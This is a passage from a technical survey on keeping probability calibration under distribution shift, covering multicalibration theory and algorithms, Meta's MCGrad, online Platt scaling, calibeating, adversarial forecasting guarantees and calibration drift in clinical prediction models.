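Before relying on any of these methods, an engineer can leave out each known domain in turn, fit the correction on the others and measure the error on the one left out. This estimates the error on a new domain that differs from the known ones about as much as they differ from each other. The error could be much larger on a target that differs more, such as a new kind of task for an agent that must decide whether to act or ask. Multicalibration replaces the list of known domains with a much larger family of groups, defined by a class of functions, so that more of the possible targets resemble a group the model was calibrated on.

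## Multicalibration as protection against unknown shifts

Multicalibration means calibration within every group in a large family of groups, which may overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to prevent a form of discrimination. A lender's model could be calibrated for a disadvantaged community as a whole by giving everyone in it the same low score, which would be unfair to the members who would reliably repay.

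A model that is calibrated within every group stays calibrated when only the proportions of the groups change. An engineer can calibrate it this way using only source labels, before seeing any target data.

### From calibration to multicalibration

Let $g(x)$ be 1 if input $x$ belongs to a group and 0 if it does not. A model $f$ is multicalibrated for a family of groups if, for every group $g$ in the family and every score $v$,

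$$P(Y=1\mid f(X)=v,\ g(X)=1)=v.$$

If the family has only one group, which contains everyone, this is ordinary calibration.

Calibrating on each known domain resembles multicalibration with one group per domain, but whether an example belongs to a group depends only on its input. The input may not show which domain, such as which hospital, the example came from, and $p(y\mid x)$ may differ between domains. Multicalibration also uses many more groups than there are known domains. For example, it might use every group that a combination of four attributes can describe, so a single input belongs to many groups.

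Multiaccuracy is a weaker condition, which requires only the average score in each group to be right:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y-f(X)\mid g(X)=1]=0.$$

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use two examples to show how these conditions differ. Suppose everyone in a group has a probability of 1/2, but a model gives half of them a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0. The average is right, but neither score is calibrated. Now suppose half of a group always repays loans and half never does, and a model gives everyone a score of 1/2. The model is calibrated on the group but not on either half, so it fails multicalibration if the family of groups includes the halves.

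No model fitted on a sample meets the definition exactly, so researchers allow a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, uses

$$\max_{h}\sum_v\Bigl|\mathbb{E}\bigl[h(X)\,\mathbf 1\{f(X)=v\}\,(Y-v)\bigr]\Bigr|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The function $h$ can mark a group, or more generally give each input a weight. When $h$ marks a group, the sum is the group's calibration error multiplied by its share of the data. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a group that makes up 5% of the data may therefore still have a calibration error of 0.20.

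### Finding a residual and correcting it

The usual algorithm searches for a group and a score level where the model is wrong on average, corrects the scores there, and repeats. This version follows Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*:

1. Round the scores to a grid, so that each level has enough examples.
2. For each group and score level, compute the residual $\Delta$, the frequency of $Y=1$ minus the score.
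3. Find the combination with the largest $P\Delta^2$, where $P$ is its share of the data, and add $\Delta$ to its scores.
4. Round again, and repeat until every group's error is within the tolerance.

Suppose a language model answers four kinds of question, 250 of each, always with confidence 0.80. The family has four groups: mathematics, general, long and short questions.

| Questions | Accuracy | Confidence at the start | After correcting mathematics and general | After correcting long and short |
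|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, general | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Long, general | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Short, mathematics | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Long, mathematics | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The model starts out calibrated overall because its average accuracy is 0.80. The algorithm first lowers the confidence on mathematics to 0.70 and raises it on general questions to 0.90. After that, the long questions with a score of 0.70 are exactly the long mathematics questions, so the algorithm can correct them separately even though they are not a group in the family.

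The algorithm stops because every correction lowers the mean squared error, which cannot fall below zero. Within the corrected set, the fall is

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-f)^2]-\mathbb{E}[(Y-f-\Delta)^2]=2\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[Y-f]-\Delta^2=\Delta^2,$$

so the overall error falls by $P\Delta^2$. The first correction in the example lowers it by $0.5\times0.10^2=0.005$. For multiaccuracy, if every group has at least a share $\gamma$ of the data and the algorithm corrects only residuals above $\alpha$, each step lowers the error by at least $\gamma\alpha^2$. It can then take at most $1/(\gamma\alpha^2)$ steps, or 2,000 with $\gamma=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.1$. Full multicalibration also terminates, although rounding the scores gives back part of each improvement.

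Checking every group is impossible when the family of groups is very large. Engineers instead train a regression, called the auditor, to predict the residuals from the inputs. If it succeeds, its output shows where to correct the original model's predictions and in which direction.

### How many source labels it takes

Each correction changes which inputs share a score, so the sets the algorithm checks next depend on data it has already used. This reuse makes overfitting more likely and complicates the guarantees. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' original bound on the number of labels grows as $1/(\alpha^{5.5}\gamma^{1.5})$ times the logarithm of the number of groups.

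Okoroafor's results from October 2026 are much better. In these results, the measure of a family's richness is its VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that the family can split into two parts in every possible way. The last column uses $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $d=10$ and omits constants and logarithms.

| Way of searching the family | Labels needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier boosting algorithms | $1/\varepsilon^{7}$ or more | 10,000,000 |
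| Okoroafor's algorithm, which trains an auditor | $d/\varepsilon^{3}$ | 10,000 |
| Checking the whole family | $1/\varepsilon^{3}+d/\varepsilon^{2}$ | 2,000 |

No algorithm can avoid the factor $1/\varepsilon^3$ in general, so halving the tolerance $\varepsilon$ takes about eight times as many labels. These labels come from the source, where they are often plentiful, but multicalibration needs far more of them than the 16 target labels that can be enough to refit a temperature.

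Okoroafor also proves that measuring the multicalibration error of a finished model can be computationally harder than training a multicalibrated one. For some families of groups, a regulator may therefore be unable to check efficiently a supplier's claim that a model is multicalibrated.

### Why calibration carries over to the target

Under covariate shift, an average over the target equals an average over the source with each input multiplied by its importance weight $w(x)$. For every score $v$,

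$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\bigl[\mathbf 1\{f(X)=v\}(Y-v)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\bigl[w(X)\,\mathbf 1\{f(X)=v\}(Y-v)\bigr].$$

Summing the absolute value of the left side over all scores gives the target ECE, with one bin per score. If $w$ belongs to the family of functions $h$, then by multicalibration the same sum for the right side is at most $\varepsilon$, so the target ECE is also at most $\varepsilon$.

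Suppose $w$ is only close to some $h$ in the family. Writing $w=h+(w-h)$, and using the fact that $|Y-v|$ is never more than 1, gives

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{target}}\le\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\bigl|w(X)-h(X)\bigr|.$$

The engineer doesn't need to know $w$ or find the closest $h$, because the bound holds for every $h$ in the family at once. One model can therefore serve many targets, whereas importance weighting requires refitting for each target.

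Large weights make the guarantee weaker. In the example with easy and hard inputs, the weights are 1/3 and 7, so $w$ is 1/3 times the indicator of easy inputs plus 7 times the indicator of hard ones. If the family contains these two groups, the target ECE is at most $(1/3+7)\varepsilon$. An error of 0.01 on the source could become as much as 0.073 on the target. If the source has no hard inputs at all, the theorem gives no guarantee, because multicalibration needs overlap just as weighting does.

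Multiaccuracy gives a similar bound without the score levels:

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[Y-f(X)]\bigr|\le\alpha+\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\bigl|w(X)-h(X)\bigr|.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest weighted residual on the source. This bound guarantees only that the average score on the target is nearly right, so high scores could still be too high and low scores too low.

### Universal adaptability and propensity weighting

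Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, proved the transfer result for averages and compared their method with propensity weighting, the statistician's version of importance weighting with a domain classifier. The propensity score is the estimated probability that a person came from the source. A predictor is universally adaptable if its estimate for any target is nearly as accurate as one from propensity weighting fitted to that target. Kim and colleagues call their condition multicalibration, but note that their main theorem uses the multiaccuracy version.

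They tested the method on two American health surveys with about 20,000 adults each, using outcomes from the first to estimate the share of people in the second who died within 15 years. Mortality was 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second. Their method trained a random forest on the first survey, then used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, to find and correct residuals. The figures are absolute errors in percentage points, and the last two columns cover 12 groups by sex, age and ethnicity.

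| Method | Uses target inputs for fitting | Whole population | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source average | No | 10.1 | 6.5 | 18.6 |
| Propensity weighting | Yes | 2.4 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Propensity weighting, fitted for each group | Yes | – | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| Random forest | No | 1.1 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Random forest on weighted data | Yes | 0.4 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Random forest with corrections | No | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

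The corrected forest was the most accurate across the groups, although it was fitted without data from the second survey. The ordinary forest had already removed most of the error for the whole population, and the corrections roughly halved the remaining error. The test was favourable to the method because the auditor's features included sex, age and ethnicity. It also measured averages, not calibration, so it doesn't show what share of the target ECE the method would remove.

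In a second test, Kim and colleagues estimated voting rates from 31,319 online interviews and made the shift progressively stronger by raising the odds of the propensity score to higher powers. Propensity weighting stayed almost unbiased, but its estimates varied widely. Corrections from ridge regression kept the error low and varied less. Corrections from decision trees worked when a tree had generated the shift, but left considerable error when a logistic formula had generated it. The engineer therefore has to choose a family of functions that suits the shift before seeing the target.

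*Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts* (Kern, Kim and Zhou, 2024) applied the same idea to estimates of how a treatment's effect varies between patients. The method reduced bias under unknown shifts, but its guarantee covers only averages, and specialised methods used the data more efficiently when there was no shift.

### Groups defined by inputs and outcomes

The transfer proof relies on $p(y\mid x)$ staying fixed. Under conditional shift, the correct weight $w(x,y)=q(x,y)/p(x,y)$ depends on the label as well as the input. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) therefore extends multicalibration to functions $h(x,y)$. It proves that if the family of functions contains the weight for every target under consideration, no adjustment of the scores could lower the squared error on any of those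 targets by more than $2\sqrt\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerance for the squared residuals. With $\alpha=0.0001$, the limit is 0.02.

Such a model may not exist if the weights depend on the label. When groups depend only on inputs, the true probability $P(Y=1\mid x)$ is always multicalibrated, so there is at least one solution. But in the two targets that look the same, every input is identical and the label rate is 1/4 in one and 3/4 in the other. If the family contains the weights for both targets, the same score must equal both 1/4 and 3/4. In the extreme case $h(x,y)=y$, every score would have to equal the label.

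The extension therefore still needs assumptions, because the engineer has to choose a set of conditional shifts that leaves some useful relation between inputs and labels unchanged. One choice is to include the weights that turn the pooled source data into each known domain. Wu and colleagues prove that multicalibration for this set is equivalent to invariance, the property that Wald and colleagues linked to calibration on every domain. In the X-ray example, a model would be invariant if it used only the symptom, but not if it used the technicians' marks.

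Wu and colleagues also give an algorithm that corrects a model through a series of regressions. On data about poverty, income and power consumption, it outperformed earlier methods for prediction under shift.

Another of their theorems shows that under covariate shift, multicalibration for a rich enough family makes a model almost as accurate as possible on every target. But this guarantee is far from practical use, because a model with ten score levels would need a multicalibration error below about $4\times10^{-11}$ to guarantee a squared error within 0.3 of the best possible.

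### What repeated corrections converge to

An auditor may be able to express only simple functions, but the algorithm adds many of them together as corrections. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) shows that, with unlimited data and suitable step sizes, the loss converges to the lowest value that the starting model plus any sum of corrections can reach. The residuals are then uncorrelated with every such sum, not only with the auditor's individual functions.

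For a fixed list of groups, the sums are weighted combinations of those groups. Decision trees give a much richer family of sums, because each new tree can divide the inputs differently. The transfer guarantee then covers any importance weight that a sum of trees can approximate. In principle, this could include many of the logistic shifts on which Kim and colleagues' tree auditor failed, so the auditor may have failed because it had too little data or ran for too few rounds.

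Ye and Li also show that when the algorithm stops early with a small residual, the error on the target is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w(X)^2]}$. In the easy and hard example, this quantity is $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2. Its square is the sample size divided by the effective sample size (1,000/200), so a shift that makes weighting noisy also weakens this guarantee.

Their experiments qualify the claim that multicalibration does not reduce accuracy. More rounds reduce the residuals, but on a finite sample they can eventually increase the loss on new data, so the stopping point matters. In a simulation, a random forest often had a lower squared error than a linear model but a larger bias within groups, which shows that an accurate model is not always close to multicalibrated.

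### Groups of questions for language models

Surveys record attributes such as age and sex that can define groups, but prompts to a language model don't come with such attributes. Detommaso and colleagues therefore created groups in two ways. They clustered embeddings of the prompts, so that each cluster held similar questions. They also had the language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt and used the answers to define groups. One prompt could then belong to several groups, such as questions about mathematics and questions that need only high-school knowledge.

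The label was whether the model's answer was correct, and the starting score measured the model's confidence. If the groups separate the topics, multicalibration can correct overconfidence about academic citations and underconfidence about state capitals at the same time.

The standard algorithm tended to overfit because a group may have few examples at a given score level. Detommaso and colleagues therefore corrected all scores above or below a threshold together, which gives each correction more data. They also tested a simpler method, a logistic regression on the original score and group memberships, which guarantees only multiaccuracy.

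Across several question-answering datasets and language models, their methods substantially improved on existing ones in both accuracy and detailed measures of calibration. The transfer theorem implies that these gains should persist when users change how often they ask about each topic, but they may not persist if a new topic appears or the model's reliability changes within a cluster.

### MCGrad at Meta

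Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGRAD*, describe a version that Meta uses on hundreds of models. Engineers specify features, such as age and country, and the algorithm finds the groups:

1. Train a set of decision trees to correct the model's logits, using the features and the model's current score as inputs.
2. Add the correction, then multiply all the logits by one fitted number.
3. Repeat with the new scores until the log loss on held-out data stops improving.
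4. Refit on all the data with the number of rounds that worked best.

Including the score lets a tree select a group and a score level at the same time. The algorithm needs several rounds because correcting the scores changes which inputs share a level. If the first round increases the held-out loss, the algorithm leaves the model unchanged.

MCGrad has another safeguard for scores near 0 or 1. A thousand examples with a score of 0.001 should include only about one positive case, so they provide little evidence about whether the score is right. MCGrad therefore uses the sum of $f(1-f)$ over the examples, where $f$ is the score, to limit how finely its trees can split the data. Under this measure, the thousand examples count about as much as four examples with a score of 0.5.

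MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system on real traffic. Across more than 120 models on another internal platform, it improved log loss for 88.7% of them and ECE for 86.0%.

These tests do not isolate the effect of shift. Live traffic may differ from the training data, but Tax and colleagues did not vary the size of the difference or include a comparison without shift. MCGrad also has an advantage when there is no shift, because it uses input features while Platt scaling uses only the score. A test of robustness would fit both corrections on the same source data and measure how quickly each deteriorates as the target data become less like the source.

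### Are the groups right, and is the correction necessary?

An engineer must choose the groups, or at least the features that define them, before knowing the shift. Including every possible group would not work, because only a perfect model could be calibrated on all of them. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) point out in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that for almost any imperfect model, one can define a group on which it is miscalibrated by collecting the inputs it gets wrong. MCGrad makes the choice easier by searching over features automatically, but no search can find a group that depends on an unrecorded feature.

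Small groups cause a second problem, because calibration error measured on a small sample tends to be too high. An algorithm that corrects the largest measured error therefore tends to correct small groups that need no correction.

*Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) divides each group's error by the amount expected from chance. A group with 1% of the data then counts about one-tenth as much as the whole population for the same measured error. Without this adjustment, the paper's metric became noisy. The adjustment makes false alarms less likely, but it also makes real errors in small groups harder to detect.

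Hansen and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that ordinary training may already be enough. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two language and two image datasets, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each. On the tabular data, the algorithms did not improve the worst group's calibration for simple neural networks. Platt scaling and isotonic regression sometimes did nearly as well as multicalibration, with far less computation and no settings to tune. The multicalibration algorithms were very sensitive to their settings and worked best with a lot of data. They helped models that were poorly calibrated at the start, and some large vision and language models.

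There is a theoretical reason to expect this. If a simple correction could reduce a model's error on some group, adding it would also lower the training loss, so a flexible enough network may learn it during training. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) makes this argument, but Hansen and colleagues note that the proof assumes idealised training.

By contrast, MCGrad later improved most of the models at Meta. The two sets of results are compatible. Meta has far more data than a typical tabular benchmark, and Hansen and colleagues judged models by their worst group without adjusting for group size, so noise in small groups may have hidden some gains. Audits on held-out source data can help decide whether to multicalibrate a particular model. If no group has a larger error than chance would produce, multicalibration has little to correct and would mostly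 fit noise.

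## Recalibrating a deployed system as outcomes arrive

An engineer using multicalibration has to prepare for a shift with source data alone. Once the system is running, the engineer often finds out whether its past predictions were right, and can use these outcomes to keep adjusting the correction. These outcomes are target labels, but the target may have changed since they were recorded.

### Noise and lag in a sliding window

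The simplest approach is to refit the correction regularly on a sliding window of the $n$ most recent outcomes. A short window gives a noisy fit, while a long one still contains many outcomes from before the latest change.

Suppose a model gives every prediction a logit of 4, and its accuracy suddenly falls from 0.90 to 0.70. After each outcome, an engineer refits the temperature on the latest $n$ outcomes, so the confidence equals the model's accuracy on those outcomes. After $k$ outcomes since the drop, the confidence is too high by $0.20\,(1-k/n)$ on average, until $k$ reaches $n$.

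| Window | Standard error once full | Overconfidence after 25 outcomes | After 100 | After 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.032 | 0.175 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 800 | 0.016 | 0.194 | 0.175 | 0.10 |

The best length depends on how often accuracy changes and by how much. If it jumps by $b$ every $L$ outcomes, and a single outcome has variance $v$, the average squared error of the confidence is about

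$$\frac{b^2 n}{3L}+\frac{v}{n},$$

where the first term comes from lag and the second from noise. The sum is smallest at $n=\sqrt{3vL}/b$. For a model that switches between 0.90 and 0.70 every 1,000 outcomes, the best window is about 106 outcomes. If it switches every 10,000, the best window is about 335. Engineers rarely know $b$ or $L$ in advance, but they can replay past data with several window lengths and compare the log loss.

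Online advertising produces enough data to refit a correction very often. *Confidence-Aware Multi-Field Model Calibration* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Huawei system that predicts whether users will click on an advertisement or buy something. The system refits its correction at short intervals, such as every 30 minutes, and updates the prediction model less often.

Even in a deployed advertising system, individual advertisements may have little data. An advertising slot with 50 clicks from 500 views has an observed click rate of 10%, with a 95% interval from 7.6% to 12.9%. The system therefore moves its prediction only part of the way towards the observed rate, and further when it has more data. If the model predicted 15% for this slot, one setting of the method would correct the prediction to 11.9%. With 500 clicks from 5,000 views, the same setting would correct it to 10.9%.

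### Online Platt scaling

A sliding window discards old outcomes completely. Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, instead adjust the slope $a$ and intercept $b$ of Platt scaling a little after each outcome. For a model score $f_t$ with logit $z_t$, the method works as follows:

1. State the probability $p_t=\sigma(a_t z_t+b_t)$, starting from $a=1$ and $b=0$.
2. Observe the outcome $y_t$ and compute the gradient of the log loss, $g_t=(p_t-y_t)\,(z_t,1)$.
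3. Add $g_tg_t^{\top}$ to a matrix $A$ that accumulates past gradients and starts at 100 times the identity matrix.
4. Subtract $10A^{-1}g_t$ from $(a_t,b_t)$, and limit the result to a large fixed range.

Suppose the first score has a logit of 4, a probability of 0.982. If the outcome is 0, the update changes $a$ to 0.66 and $b$ to −0.08, and the next input with the same score gets a probability of 0.929. If the outcome is 1, the probability rises only to 0.983. The matrix $A$ grows with every outcome, so later updates tend to be smaller.

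The method's guarantee concerns regret, which is its total log loss minus the total log loss of the best fixed slope and intercept chosen in hindsight. If all scores lie between 0.01 and 0.99 and the comparison covers pairs with $a^2+b^2\le B^2$, the regret after $T\ge10$ outcomes is at most

$$2\,(e^B+10B)\log T+1,$$

for any $B\ge1$ and any sequence of inputs and outcomes. With $B=2$, this is an average of 0.05 per prediction after 10,000 outcomes and less than 0.001 after a million.

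The best fixed correction may be poor when the data changes. If accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.70 halfway through, that correction is off by 10 points throughout, like the single temperature for hospitals A and B. A method with zero regret relative to it could make the same errors. Gupta and Ramdas suggest that algorithms with guarantees for recent data could do better under drift.

The method adapted well in three simulations of gradual drift. Each had 6,000 data points, and the first 1,000 were used to train the model. In one simulation, the share of label 1 fell from 95% to 5% while the distribution of inputs within each class stayed the same. By the odds formula for label shift, the correct logits fell by about 4.9 between the training data and the end of the simulation. Online Platt scaling followed this change closely.

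In a simulation of covariate drift, the average input moved from 0 to 24, and the probability of label 1 alternated between 0.1 and 0.9 every five units. Around the middle of the test stream, the model's scores no longer matched this pattern, and online Platt scaling could do little except make the predictions less confident. In the last 500 points, the model's predictions were the opposite of the truth, and online Platt scaling learned to reverse them.

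Gupta and Ramdas also tested online Platt scaling on four real datasets that they sorted to create drift. In one, they arranged 12,000 bank customers roughly by age, trained a random forest on the first 1,000 and used the next 1,000 for an initial Platt fit. Over 100 runs, online Platt scaling had lower calibration error than the uncorrected model, the initial Platt fit left unchanged, and a Platt fit repeated every 500 customers on all past outcomes. The repeated fit was almost as good as online Platt scaling on the real data but much worse in further simulations of drift.

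### Calibeating

Platt scaling can produce only certain curves, so some miscalibration may remain even with the best fit. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives a simple correction without this limit. It replaces each score with the average of all past outcomes at that score level. If a model has given 0.75 many times and the event followed in 85% of those cases, the next 0.75 becomes 0.85. This is equivalent to adding the average past error at that level to the score.

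The name refers to beating a forecaster by the amount of its calibration error. Let $K$ be the average squared calibration error of the original scores and $m$ the number of score levels. After $t$ outcomes,

$$\text{Brier}_{\text{corrected}}\le\text{Brier}_{\text{original}}-K+m\,\frac{\ln t+1}{t}.$$

With 10 levels and 10,000 outcomes, the last term is 0.01. The corrected scores therefore do nearly as well as if the engineer had known the final average at every level from the start.

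The proof compares the running averages with the final one. Let $\bar y_i$ be the average of the first $i$ outcomes at a level. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-\bar y_n)^2=\sum_{i=1}^n\Bigl(1-\frac1i\Bigr)(y_i-\bar y_{i-1})^2.$$

The left side is the squared error from stating the final average every time. Stating the previous average each time increases this error by at most $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n$, which is no larger than $\ln n+1$. The identity is algebraic, so the guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes.

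But the average gives old outcomes as much weight as new ones, so the corrected confidence adapts slowly. If the first 1,000 outcomes at a level have a rate of 0.90 and later ones have a rate of 0.70, the corrected confidence is still 0.88 after 100 new outcomes and 0.80 after 1,000. It takes 9,000 new outcomes to reach 0.72. A sliding window at each level would adapt faster, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

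Gupta and Ramdas applied this correction to the output of online Platt scaling, using ten score levels. The combination had the lowest calibration error in all their experiments, with and without drift. It barely reduced the scores' ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones, usually by less than 0.005 on their measure.

*Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that no method can make the total extra loss grow more slowly than $\ln t$ under the Brier score or log loss. It also shows how to compete with several forecasters at once. With $N$ forecasters and $m$ score levels each, the total extra loss over $T$ rounds grows as $\log N+m\log T$. An engineer who can't choose a window length could therefore run several windows as separate forecasters, round their outputs to a common grid and combine them with little extra loss.

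### Outcomes chosen by an adversary

Calibeating lowers the Brier score of any forecaster, but the new forecasts may not be calibrated. No deterministic method can guarantee calibration on every sequence, because an adversary who can predict the next forecast can choose outcome 1 whenever the forecast is 0.5 or lower and outcome 0 whenever it is higher. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 0.5, and forecasts of the same value are always wrong in the same direction.

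Forecasters can stay calibrated against the adversary by choosing at random between nearby numbers, as long as the adversary must fix the outcome before seeing the draw. Gupta and Ramdas use an algorithm from 1999 that does this. Suppose the event followed 53% of past forecasts in the range 0.4–0.5 and 48% of those in the range 0.5–0.6. On average, forecasts in the lower range have been too low by at least 0.03, and those in the upper range too high by at least 0.02. The algorithm then forecasts 0.45 with probability 0.4 and 0.55 with probability 0.6.

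Another outcome of 1 would increase the error at 0.45 and reduce the error at 0.55, and an outcome of 0 would do the reverse. With these probabilities the two effects balance, since $0.4\times0.03=0.6\times0.02$, so the adversary gains nothing from either outcome. The forecasts still differ by only 0.10.

Applying this algorithm separately at each score level of online Platt scaling gives a guarantee for the expected calibration error after $T$ outcomes:

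$$\mathrm{ECE}\le\frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{2}{\epsilon\sqrt T},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the width of a level. With ten levels, the bound is 0.25 after 10,000 outcomes and 0.07 after a million. In the experiments, the deterministic correction was better calibrated than this randomised one, although it has no such guarantee.

Real outcomes are rarely adversarial, but the adversarial guarantee is useful because it covers every kind of shift, including conditional shift, which no method can be guaranteed to handle without labels. Still, a calibrated forecast can be useless. When Gupta and Ramdas ran the 1999 algorithm on five years of hourly rain records from Pittsburgh without any other forecast, it ended up predicting 0.35 every time, close to the actual rate of about 0.37.

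### What a long-run average allows

All these guarantees apply to an average over the whole sequence. If a model is overconfident by 20 percentage points on 500 predictions after a change and calibrated on the other 9,500, those 500 add only 1 percentage point to the average error. Errors in opposite directions at the same score can also cancel if they occur at different times. A method can therefore meet its guarantee while giving badly wrong probabilities for days after a change.

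Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments*, study forecasts that use only past outcomes and give guarantees that depend on how much the data changes. If $T$ rounds divide into $W$ consecutive stretches, each with a constant true probability, the total calibration error is at most about $\sqrt{WT}$, and the algorithm doesn't need to know $W$. Explicit algorithms designed for outcomes chosen by an adversary guarantee only about $T^{2/3}$.

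For 10,000 outcomes, dividing by $T$ and ignoring constants and logarithms gives an average error of 0.010 with no change, 0.014 with one sudden change and 0.046 against an adversary. The 0.014 figure averages over the whole sequence, so it doesn't limit the error in the first hundred predictions after the change.

### Two ways to keep calibration and accuracy

*Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary* (Kuleshov and Ermon, 2017) introduced the problem of making forecasts calibrated on any sequence without losing the original model's accuracy. The method divides the model's scores into intervals and runs a separate randomised calibration algorithm in each one.

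A guarantee that recalibration will preserve accuracy requires a proper loss that is bounded and changes smoothly enough. Kuleshov and Ermon show why the loss must be proper with the repeating sequence 0, 0, 1. A calibrated forecaster that sees no pattern states 1/3 every time, for an average absolute error of 0.44. Always stating 0 gives an average absolute error of 0.33. Absolute error is an improper loss, and under it, recalibration would make an accurate forecaster look worse.

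*Faster Recalibration of an Online Predictor via Approachability* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Sun, 2023) replaces the separate algorithms with one. It treats the problem as a repeated game whose result is a list containing the calibration error at each score level and the loss relative to the original model. Blackwell's approachability theorem gives the conditions under which a player can bring the average of such a list into a target region, whatever the opponent does. Kuleshov and Ermon's method can also use approachability inside each interval, but the newer method controls accuracy directly rather than through the calibration bound.

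| | Kuleshov and Ermon | Okoroafor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about outcomes | None | None |
| Loss | Proper, bounded and smooth enough | Strictly proper and smooth enough |
| Calibration error | $\epsilon+1/(\epsilon\sqrt T)$ | $\epsilon+1/\sqrt{\epsilon T}$ |
| Average extra loss | $\epsilon+1/(\epsilon\sqrt T)$ | $\epsilon^2+1/\sqrt{\epsilon T}$ |
| Outcomes for an extra loss of 0.1 | 10,000 | 316 |
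| Outcomes for an extra loss of 0.05 | 160,000 | 1,789 |

The rates leave out constants, so the last two rows show only the scale of the difference. The engineer can also trade calibration error against extra loss. With 10,000 outcomes, the newer method's rates are about 0.046 for both, or about 0.158 for calibration error and 0.025 for extra loss if accuracy matters more.

*Calibrated Regression Against an Adversary Without Regret* (Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov, 2023) extended the interval method to numerical predictions. On a dataset of buildings' energy efficiency, the extended method reduced calibration error from 0.332 to 0.116, while a version without randomisation reduced it to 0.170.

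### Drift in clinical models

Clinical researchers have studied the same problem under the name calibration drift. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* describes how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, quickly went out of date because patients' outcomes improved. By contrast, researchers update QRISK, another clinical model, every year.

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel compared ways to update a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant (*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, 2021). They fitted it to 2,853 American patients from 2007 to 2009, of whom 17.8% died within a year. Among the 10,948 patients from 2010 to 2015, only 13.2% did. This later period averaged about 456 patients and 60 deaths per quarter.

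The table shows the results of updating every quarter with data from either the latest quarter or the latest eight. The calibration slope is the slope that Platt scaling would fit to the predictions on new patients. Its ideal value is 1, and lower values mean the predictions are too extreme.

| Update | Numbers refitted | Brier score, 1 quarter | Brier score, 8 quarters | Slope, 1 quarter | Slope, 8 quarters |
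|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Whole model | 15 | 0.118 | 0.113 | 0.02 | 0.76 |

Refitting the whole model on a single quarter's data was no better than leaving it unchanged, because 60 deaths are too few to estimate 15 parameters. The simple corrections worked with any window, and updating them every two years instead of every quarter raised the Brier score only from 0.113 to 0.114. All the gains were small in absolute terms. Giving every patient the average risk of 13.2% would have scored 0.115, so the old model had become worse than a constant prediction and the updated ones were barely better.

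Newer data also favor simple updates. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) fitted a score to a 2015 survey of American students and applied it to four later surveys. It ranked students about equally well each time, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.86, but overestimated the average risk in three of the four. With 250 new labels, refitting the whole model raised the Brier score by about 0.005, and adjusting only the intercept was better in all 50 repetitions. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* also recommends intercept recalibration as a simple option across periods and regions.

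An engineer can monitor a deployed model's calibration and update the model only when necessary. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* tested this on COVID-19 patients in New York, where treatments and survival changed rapidly during the first wave. After every 500 new patients, the system checked calibration on the latest 2,000 and updated its model if miscalibration exceeded a threshold. The updated versions of all three types of model outperformed the originals throughout the later waves.

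### Language models and changing conversations

The same online methods work for a language model that states its confidence, since they need only a score and whether the answer was right. But that confidence can change during a conversation. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* measures ECE separately at each turn and finds that user feedback, such as attempts to persuade the model, can worsen calibration. A correction based only on first answers would miss this, so engineers should record the turn number with each outcome.

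Fang and colleagues' rehearsal method could use live outcomes instead of practice questions. Its summary of the model's past over- or underconfidence would then need regular updating, which involves the same tradeoff between noise and lag as a sliding window.

### Delayed outcomes

Online methods usually assume that each outcome arrives before the next prediction, but in practice outcomes can arrive much later. In the lung transplant study, Schnellinger and colleagues updated the model on one quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's, but a hospital would have to wait a year to learn which patients survived. A real system would therefore lag by about four more quarters than the one they simulated.

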